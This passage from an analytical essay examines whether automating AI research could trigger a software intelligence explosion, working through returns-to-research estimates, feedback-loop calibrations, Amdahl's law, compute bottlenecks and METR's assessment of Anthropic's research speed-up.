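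Even long records can have this problem. Erdil and colleagues examined US productivity and research effort from 1948 to 2014, using data from Bloom and colleagues. The two series rose so closely together (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. They could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity.

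### The estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for several kinds of software. The table shows their central estimates beside the one for the US economy.

| Field | What A measures | What E measures | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 |
| Stockfish chess engine | Computing needed for a given playing strength | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
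| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | Efficiency of the software | Number of authors | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Training efficiency | Number of authors | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | Number of authors | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | Efficiency of the software | Number of authors | 3.5 |

Chess has the best data, because Stockfish's developers estimate the Elo gain from each update and record their tests. The researchers converted Elo points into computing, counting every 100 points as about a doubling. This corrects for Elo being a logarithmic scale and follows their rule that the scale should be one on which exponentially growing effort eventually produces exponential growth in A.

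The standard error for chess is 0.15, so the estimate of 0.83 is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold. The other four software estimates are based on much less data. For each, the researchers combined a single average growth rate for efficiency with broad starting assumptions about the parameters. None of the four is significantly above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* therefore puts more weight on chess, and concludes that the evidence for a singularity from software alone is not strong. This seems the right reading of the table, although one chess engine is a narrow basis for judging AI research.

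Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about r. They start from the computer vision estimate of 1.4, with a central 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4, and make two upward adjustments. Training efficiency leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning and software that lets a model use tools, and they think including these could raise r by up to a factor of two. It also leaves out some new capabilities, which could plausibly double r again. Their best guess is an r of roughly 1 to 4, which they cut to 0.5 to 2 because the historical data come from a period of growing compute.

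Both adjustments are in a reasonable direction, but their sizes were not measured. For r to double, the improvements missing from the data must have grown as fast as the ones the data include, without any faster growth in research effort. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a later simulation, also relies on rough guesses. One commenter on it worried that readers would mistake its formal presentation for evidence, and the same concern applies to these adjustments.

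In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI published new estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, again measuring effort by the number of people publishing papers. According to GovAI, which relies on their work, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. These ranges assume that the equation is correct and that the data measure the right things, so the real uncertainty is larger.

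### What the central values predict

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields gives GovAI its λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01. With these values, r is 1.39 and the growth exponent is 1.39 as well, which is a coincidence that comes from β being so close to 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(−0.39), or 0.76, times as long as the last. GovAI sets the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The next doublings take 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, and all of them together take:

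4.5 / (1 − 0.763) = 19 months

After about 17 months, the growth rate is ten times its starting level, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. By then, A has grown about 370-fold. If 4.5 months is the doubling time at the starting growth rate rather than the actual length of the first doubling, the divergence comes after 16.7 months.

The range for r has a much larger effect. With λ still at 1.40, growth diverges at 74 months at the low end of the language model range and at 9 months at the high end. At the low end of the computer vision range, each doubling takes 44% longer than the last and growth never diverges.

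The separate values of λ and β also matter, although it is mainly their ratio that can be estimated from historical data. The next table holds r at 1.39 and the first doubling time at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until the growth rate is ten times as high | Growth in A by then | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months | 370-fold | 19 months |
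| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months | 3,900-fold | 26 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months | 15 million-fold | 49 months |

All three rows have the same returns ratio and would look the same in a record of steady growth, but growth accelerates much less when λ is low. By the time A has grown a thousandfold, the growth rate is 15 times its starting value in the first row and only 2.6 times in the last. If growth hit a ceiling at that point, the explosion would be far milder in the last case than in the first. Even an exact estimate of r is therefore not enough to predict how fast progress would become.

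### What a λ above 1 would mean

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. A team of 1,000 people would then do about 16 times as much research in one year as one person would in 1,000 years. People sometimes achieve more together than separately because they can specialise or exchange ideas, but it is hard to believe that this holds for every doubling of the workforce. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to additional research inputs.

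The problem is clearer when the workforce grows suddenly. GovAI calculates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models used an average of 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though GovAI gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost about as much to run as today's systems. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, so the workforce would grow at least about a thousandfold.

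With λ = 1.40, a thousand times as much effort makes research nearly 16,000 times as fast. A doubling that now takes 4.5 months would take 12 minutes. With λ = 1 it would take just over three hours, and with λ = 0.5 about four days. A single training run can take months, so the first two results are absurd and even the third is doubtful.

GovAI's 17-month calculation avoids this problem by leaving out the initial jump, so its first doubling takes as long under full automation as it does today. This makes the calculation conservative in one way, but it also means that it uses a λ of 1.40 for the feedback and leaves out the initial jump that the same λ implies.

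Eth and Davidson include a much smaller jump. They guess that full automation would reduce the doubling time from about six months to one or two months, although AI systems would soon contribute orders of magnitude more labour than people. If a hundredfold increase in effort makes research six times as fast, λ is only about 0.4. They may also have allowed for shortages of other inputs, so their guess is not strictly an estimate of λ. Still, it suggests that even people who take an intelligence explosion seriously do not expect 1.40 to hold for very large increases in labour.

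The high value may come from the method, because the estimate depends heavily on prior assumptions when growth rates provide little information about λ. Growing compute could also have raised the estimate, if it sped up research while the number of researchers was rising and the model attributed all the progress to the researchers. Solomonoff expected in 1985 that λ would be higher for AI systems, because machines can share what they know in full detail, but this would not explain the estimate of 1.40, which comes from human researchers.

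### Why the estimates could be wrong

An incomplete count of researchers still gives the right r if it always includes the same share of them, such as one in three, because it then grows at the same rate as the full number. The estimate of r is wrong when the number of researchers left out grows at a different rate from the number counted.

This is likely in AI, because ideas move between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information around layers of a neural network and came largely from computer vision research. Counting only language researchers leaves out the people who developed these connections, but counting everyone in AI includes many people whose work is unrelated to language models. The narrow count tends to give a lower r, because new fields start with so few people that they often grow faster than the wider areas they belong to. Ho and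 Whitfill suspect that counting academics as well as company staff would raise estimates of r based on company data, because academic research has probably grown more slowly.

Efficiency is also hard to measure. Forethought cites an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. If research effort doubled every 12 months, r would be 1.5 with the central estimate, 2.4 at the fast end of the range and 0.86 at the slow end. This uncertainty alone could put r on either side of the threshold.

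Training efficiency may also be the wrong quantity to use. The model should track how many more AI researchers the same computers can run, which depends on how much compute each one uses. The price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, according to figures that GovAI cites. Part of this fall comes from cheaper hardware, and nobody has estimated r from the part that comes from software.

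The most serious problem is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill show how much this matters with a second calculation, based on OpenAI after late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. The corresponding continuous growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. If staff are the only input, r is 1.1/0.85, or 1.3. If compute counts for two-thirds of the input and staff for one-third, the combined input grew at a rate of 1.15 and r is 0.96.

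The same record therefore gives an r above or below 1 depending on how one counts compute. The second figure still does not apply to an explosion on fixed hardware, because it describes what happens when both compute and labour grow. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) addresses this by treating compute and labour as separate inputs. Any such correction lowers the estimated effect of adding researchers alone.

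Growing compute may also have made new ideas easier to find. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves efficiency a lot when developers use large amounts of compute but fairly little when they use small amounts. Each increase in compute may have opened up a new set of easy improvements that only worked at the larger scale. With fixed compute, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale, and β could be much higher than in the past. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, as one would expect if software progress depended on hardware.

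Even a perfect estimate of r would describe only the past. Economists have mostly tested Jones's equation on economies and industries that grow by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and the equation contains no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Eventually, r must also fall below 1, because fixed hardware can do only so much. Eth and Davidson argue that r is more likely to be above 1 if full automation comes soon, since people will have used up fewer of the available improvements by then.

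Some of these problems may make the estimates too low. The data mostly omit improvements made after training and gains in capability, and better AI systems might also find ways to learn more from small experiments. But the problems with compute are specific to the case the model describes, in which software improves while hardware does not. For that case, the published central estimates are more likely to be too high than too low.

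### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments because they do not think better statistics on the same history will settle the question. Their proposals include giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much they improve an algorithm. In the historical record, companies with more compute also had more researchers, came later and could build on more ideas. Random assignment, which the data on the US economy lacked, removes these connections.

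A second kind of experiment would test whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, a large workforce could make progress with small experiments, and fixed compute would be less of an obstacle. A third would measure how much of the apparent progress in software comes from better training data. If most of it does, an explosion from software alone becomes less likely, because AI researchers might not be able to produce good data as easily as they produce code.

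These experiments would be much more informative than another estimate based on counting authors, but they have limits, which Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. Testing whether an idea works at the largest scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. An experiment with a few dozen human teams would also provide little evidence about what happens when the workforce grows a thousandfold, so it could not rule out a λ that falls as effort rises.

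Companies could provide some of the missing evidence without any experiment. GovAI recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. With those figures, outsiders would not have to guess how much weight to give compute, which Ho and Whitfill had to do for OpenAI.

### Do diminishing returns rule out an explosion?

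The philosopher David Thorstad objects that ideas get harder to find. As researchers use up the easy improvements, each new one takes more work, so a self-improving AI would run into diminishing returns. The evidence for this trend is strong. Bloom and colleagues found it in every field they examined, and M. Clancy's review for the OECD reports considerable agreement about what the data show, despite intense debate over the claim.

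However, Jones's equation already includes the trend, since ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero. In GovAI's calculation, β is 1.01, so every doubling of A halves the growth rate that a fixed workforce can achieve. Growth still accelerates because every doubling of A also doubles the workforce. Human research never had such strong feedback, since doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers in the industry.

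Chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, yet they have one of the highest returns ratios. Research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while chip density doubled about 21.5 times, which gives an r of about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar values, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though they say both may be somewhat too high. Even large diminishing returns can therefore be far too weak to prevent acceleration, if the output feeds back fully into research effort.

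Thorstad's objection succeeds only if β is larger than λ. Estimates of r for the whole economy, 0.25 from Erdil and colleagues and 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, support him. If AI research resembled the economy as a whole, the feedback would fade. But those estimates depend on the assumption that the measured research effort caused the productivity growth, and Erdil and colleagues found only weak evidence that it did.

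*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* questions why research productivity has fallen. Good ideas could be running out, or something could be wrong with how people do research. AI researchers would face the first problem but might avoid some of the second. This weakens the historical case for a high β, though it is not evidence that β is low.

Thorstad's other evidence, that exponential gains in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction, is a bigger problem for the model. In the model, doubling A provides twice as many researchers of the same ability, which partly avoids the problem, but only if adding such researchers keeps producing progress. If AI research increasingly needs better researchers, and their ability rises only with the logarithm of A, then E is proportional to log A instead of A. The growth rate becomes proportional to (log A)^λ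 × A^(−β), which eventually falls towards zero for any β above zero, however large r is. Historical estimates of r mostly count researchers and tests, so they provide almost no evidence about which case applies.

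## Feedback while people still do part of the research

Under full automation, doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce. Today people still do part of the research and better AI speeds up only the rest, so the same doubling adds less research effort. The size of this reduction affects whether the feedback can already accelerate progress.

### Speeding up part of a project

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and each task can start only when the one before it is finished. AI can do the tasks that take up 90 of those days. Even if it does them instantly, the other tasks still take ten days, so the project goes at most ten times as fast. If AI does its tasks ten times as fast as people, they take nine days and the whole project takes 19, a speed-up of about 5.3 times.

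If AI speeds up a share q of the work by a factor f, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − q + q/f)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speed-up for several cases.

| Share of the work AI can do | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

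If AI keeps doing the same set of tasks, the feedback weakens as AI gets faster. Suppose AI does 90% of the work. When it is only as fast as people, making it 1% faster makes the project 0.9% faster. Once it is a hundred times as fast, another 1% makes the project only 0.08% faster, because AI's tasks now take up just 8% of the remaining time. The feedback stays strong only if AI takes over new tasks, and each new task matters more as fewer remain. If AI is instantaneous, raising its share from 50% to 55% makes research 11% faster, while raising it from 90% to 95% makes research twice as fast. Partial automation could therefore bring modest gains for years and then very large ones as the last tasks are automated.

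This is a limiting case, since researchers can change how they work. If coding takes almost no time, a team might test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a week choosing one, which would make the gain larger than in the table.

The same arithmetic applies to the software the researchers are improving. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient cuts the total computation to 55%, so overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause growth spurts, in which efficiency rises quickly until the process AI can't improve uses most of the computation.

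### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues do not try to list every task. They ask how much total research effort rises when AI systems become more capable, whatever mix of tasks is behind the rise. Let A again be software efficiency (here, efficiency in training), C capability and E research effort. The core of their model is a loop with three links:

1. Capability raises research productivity. If C rises by 1%, E rises by u%.
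2. Research raises efficiency. This is Jones's equation, dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β).
3. Efficiency raises capability. If A rises by 1%, C rises by v%.

A 1% rise in A therefore raises E by u × v per cent, so E is proportional to A^(uv). Putting that into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λuv − β)

The growth rate of A rises if λuv is larger than β. Dividing by β gives the condition in terms of the returns ratio, r = λ/β:

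r × u × v > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration because growth speeds up even with a fixed supply of human researchers and computing power. If the elasticities stay constant, the acceleration continues until growth becomes infinite in finite time. If one of them falls, as u does in the example with a fixed set of tasks, the acceleration can stop. The model for full automation is the special case in which u × v is 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

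The product on the left, which can be called L, is the strength of the loop. A loop with L below 1 can still speed up progress considerably while companies keep adding people and computers. Suppose those additions alone would make efficiency grow at a rate h. Feedback adds L times the actual growth rate g, so g = h + L × g, which gives:

g = h / (1 − L)

With L at 0.2, efficiency eventually grows 1.25 times as fast as it would without feedback. With L at 0.5 it grows twice as fast, and with L at 0.8 five times as fast. AI can therefore make progress several times faster, which is enough for compressed progress, without making it self-sustaining.

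### Putting numbers into the loop

To calibrate the model, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score. They set C equal to e^ECI because ECI points behave like a logarithm. v is then the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of A rises by 1, and u is roughly the proportional gain in research effort per ECI point.

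They take v to be about 6.5, based on the trend in ECI scores against the computing power used to train each model. Doubling training compute then adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. At the growth rates the paper cites, efficiency triples each year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, so the ECI should rise by 16 to 18 points a year. This is close to the 14 to 16 points in Epoch's data.

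They set r to 1 because efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The condition then becomes u > 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by more than about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, adopting it would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

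To see why this is the threshold, suppose A rises by 10%. The ECI then rises by 0.62 points and, at 15% per point, research effort rises by 10%. With r at 1, the extra effort is exactly offset because improvements have become harder to find, so the growth rate stays the same. If effort rose by more than 10%, growth would speed up.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

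This puts L at about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also describes productivity on people's own tasks, but research needs computing power as well as labour. If labour counts for half of research effort, making it four times as productive only doubles the total, and L falls to 0.28.

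The three inputs differ in how much evidence supports them.

| Quantity | Value | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio, r | 1 | Efficiency and research inputs both grow about threefold a year | Largely a guess, because companies do not publish how they divide research spending |
| Capability from efficiency, v | 6.5 ECI points per unit of log compute | Scores of past models | Assumes that better software and more training compute have the same effect |
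| Research effort from capability, u | About 9% per ECI point | A staff survey, spread over 16 points | A guess based on people's impressions, probably too high |

The conclusion could change if r is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, counting improvements made after the main training run. That would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so the reported fourfold gain would exceed it. However, tenfold growth fits the other numbers less well than threefold growth. Combined with the same growth in training compute, it would imply a gain of 24 or 25 ECI points a year, far more than Epoch has recorded.

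Another way to estimate u uses the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, and does not depend on what staff say about themselves. If a company divides its budget sensibly and spends 10% on running AI researchers, then 1% more of them should raise total research effort by about 0.1%. Studies comparing larger models with longer running times suggest that one extra ECI point has the same effect as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. To reach the threshold, running them would therefore have to take up at least half of all research spending.

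No company has published that share. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have been 1% or less at the start of the year, and it could still have been small in July.

In a note from METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress. The paper also stresses that u has probably been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% figure is an average over 16 points, so u could be much higher for the latest models.

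### Naam's estimate

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam uses the same model in his September 2026 essay but concludes that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts L between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 0.56 in the calculation based on the fourfold gain.

Most of this gap could come from how much one trusts staff's reports of their own productivity gains. With r at 1 and v at 6.5, Naam's range implies that research became only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points. A METR survey of technical workers in early 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains replace Anthropic's fourfold figure, the loop would have to be 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger. If labour is also only part of research effort, the required increase is larger. Naam's range is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence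 available outside the leading companies in September.

His broader case is summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a November survey of the debate. He argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. He also argues that research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability should speed it up less, and that faster progress would need exponentially more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion with their own model, in which ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

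The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems within a few years. In both fields software can check answers, so AI systems can practise thousands of times. He expects progress to speed up radically once AI matches the best human researchers, because each system would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

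Patel's argument concerns future systems, so it is compatible with a weak feedback loop today. A task with easily checked answers provides some evidence against it. In July 2026, METR researchers gave AI agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Interviews with human contributors suggested that a further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns diminished rapidly even though the answers could be checked, but this was one task, and newer systems may get further before they level off.

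Naam says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His claim that there was no acceleration was the easiest part of his case to test, and METR published relevant evidence within six weeks.

### Why code and task counts are poor measures

AI companies can easily count lines of code and automated tasks, but neither count measures research productivity. According to the Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code that Anthropic published in May 2026. Suppose writing code used to take 30% of a researcher's time, and Claude now does 80% of the coding instantly. This saves 24% of the researcher's time and makes research about 1.3 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller if someone had to check the code.

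Anthropic has also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate from this how much research had sped up. A commenter on his analysis pointed out that if half of an engineer's work isn't coding, and a project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, then even instantaneous coding can only double the amount of useful code engineers produce.

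By the same reasoning, if each piece of research uses as much code as before, useful code can rise eightfold only if coding used to take up at least seven-eighths of the work. If coding took up less, each piece of research must now use more code. The extra code might go into more experiments, longer programs, or ideas that nobody would have bothered to try when code took more work to write. Another commenter described testing more product ideas than before, at lower cost, and finding good ones about as often.

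The share of tasks that AI leads has a similar problem. Anthropic put this share at 26% in August 2026. If those tasks had taken 26% of research time and now took none, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the tasks that people lead. It could be smaller if the tasks AI took over were already quick, or if people spend the time they save on supervising it.

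### Measuring the people

Controlled experiments avoid these problems by comparing how long people take with and without AI. In the best-known one, published in July 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers slower. Even the top of the range in METR's studies, a 20% gain, is hard to reconcile with a fourfold gain, though those studies mostly concern earlier models and ordinary software development. Experiments are also slow, and researchers at AI companies may be using much better systems by the time one ends.

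Self-reports are more recent, but people judge their own productivity badly. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its criticisms included the survey's small sample and framing. METR had also found in earlier research that it was difficult to get accurate answers to such questions.

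The latest self-reports are much higher than those in the September calibration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, using Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that gain. Both figures come from informal polls and interviews.

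A twelvefold gain over 16 ECI points would just reach the threshold. But the internal model is presumably well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, so the gain covers more than 16 points, and the average return since early 2025 is still below the threshold even if the reports are accurate.

The recent change from six to 12 is more informative about today's feedback loop. If staff overstate their productivity by the same proportion each time, the error cancels out in the ratio. A doubling meets the threshold if the newer model is no more than 4.5 ECI points better. If Anthropic's models were improving at about 28 points a year, almost twice the 15 points a year that Epoch measured after April 2024, they would gain 4.5 points in about two months. A gap of three or four months between the models would put L between 0.5 and 0.65, which is still below the threshold. This estimate is very rough and still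 treats labour as the whole of research effort, but it is much closer to the threshold than Naam's.

Anthropic assessed the quality of Claude's research decisions by comparing its choices about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This suggests that AI is beginning to help with research decisions, which might otherwise hold back the rest of the work. But the result does not show how much better the winning choices were, or how much they sped up the research.

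### Anthropic's speed-up

One can also measure how fast the models themselves are improving. That rate already reflects every delay and bottleneck, but with this measure it is harder to tell how much of any speed-up comes from AI.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite. The central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

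METR's staff then spent 11 weeks at the company, where they reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9.

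METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain.

This is the best available evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, but outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

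The result also seems to conflict with Epoch's public index, which has risen at a steady rate since 2024. This is partly because METR looked only at Anthropic and included its unreleased models. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models make a sustained speed-up look more likely.

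If METR is right, Naam's estimate of the loop is probably too low, but the loop could still be below the threshold. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from software and half from growing training compute. For overall progress to become twice as fast without faster growth in compute, software efficiency would have to grow three times as fast. In the formula g = h/(1 − L), this corresponds to an L of two-thirds. With Naam's values of 0.1 to 0.2, overall progress would have sped up by only 6% to 13%. A one-time improvement in research tools could also have produced a temporary speed-up without such a strong loop, and one year of data can't rule that out.

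Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the same result to estimate how much faster the researchers must have become. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She estimates that for overall progress to double, software progress must be two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as labour, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in software progress, or four- to ninefold. She raises this to perhaps tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and notes that the result is close to the twelvefold gain staff reported.

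That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the range depends on how much of research effort is assumed to be labour. The range would be about three- to fivefold if labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, and eight- to 27-fold if it counted for one-third.

Her allowance for harder improvements may also be too small. If software efficiency normally triples in a year, growing three times as fast would raise it 27-fold, making software nine times as efficient after a year as it would otherwise have been. With r and λ both at 1, keeping up that pace would then take nine times as much research effort, on top of the threefold increase needed to reach it. That is a 27-fold increase in total, well beyond what Anthropic's staff report. The speed-up may therefore have been smaller or more gradual than the headline figure, or r may be higher than 1, which would bring the loop closer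 to sustaining itself.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet this threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

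The safety threshold depends on how fast progress is, while self-sustaining acceleration requires that speed to keep rising. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could follow within a year depends on the acceleration compounding. METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". If AI takes over those tasks, u could rise sharply, as it does in Amdahl's law when few human tasks remain. Otherwise, Anthropic's progress should settle at a faster but steady pace as long as its other inputs keep growing as they have.

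## Compute and other inputs that may hold research back

Cotra's estimate of how much more productive Anthropic's researchers have become depends on what share of the input to research is labour. Most of the rest is computing power for experiments, because researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips each. If it adds a million AI researchers and no chips, each researcher has about a tenth of a chip. They can still plan better experiments, write faster code and study old results more closely, but few of them can test anything at the usual scale.

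How much they add depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. Economists call two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is zero, the company needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver for each car on the road.

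### A hundred times the labour

The standard formula assumes that σ is the same for every mix of inputs:

E = (γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

E is research effort, K is compute for experiments and L is labour, including AI labour. All three start at 1. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters at the start. When σ is 1, s is zero and the formula becomes E = K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

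Suppose compute (K) and labour (L) have equal weight, and L rises to 100 while K stays at 1. With σ = 2, s is 0.5 and research effort (E) is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. With σ = 1, E is the square root of 100, or 10. With σ = 0.5, s is −1 and E is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.98, and it stays below 2 however large L becomes.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour | Returns ratio needed for acceleration at 100 times the labour |
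|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | unlimited | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 101 |

The last column assumes full automation, so a 1% gain in software efficiency, A, adds 1% to the workforce. With σ at 1, this larger workforce adds only 0.5% to effort, and the returns ratio r has to exceed 2 instead of 1 for growth to accelerate. With σ at 0.83, extra labour adds less and less as the workforce grows, so the required ratio keeps rising.

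Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derive the long-run conditions for accelerating growth in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In the notation used here, when σ is above 1, growth eventually accelerates if r is above 1. When σ equals 1, it does so if r × (1 − γ) is above 1. When σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as A rises. In that case human researchers alone could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

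A σ below 1 still allows a burst of progress. If σ is 0.83, λ is 1 and β is 0.72, and automation suddenly multiplies the workforce by a thousand, research goes about ten times as fast. The growth rate then falls, so growth is not superexponential, but A still grows 60-fold in about ten months before the rate returns to where it started. At today's pace, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the same gain would take 27 months.

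### What AI companies' spending shows

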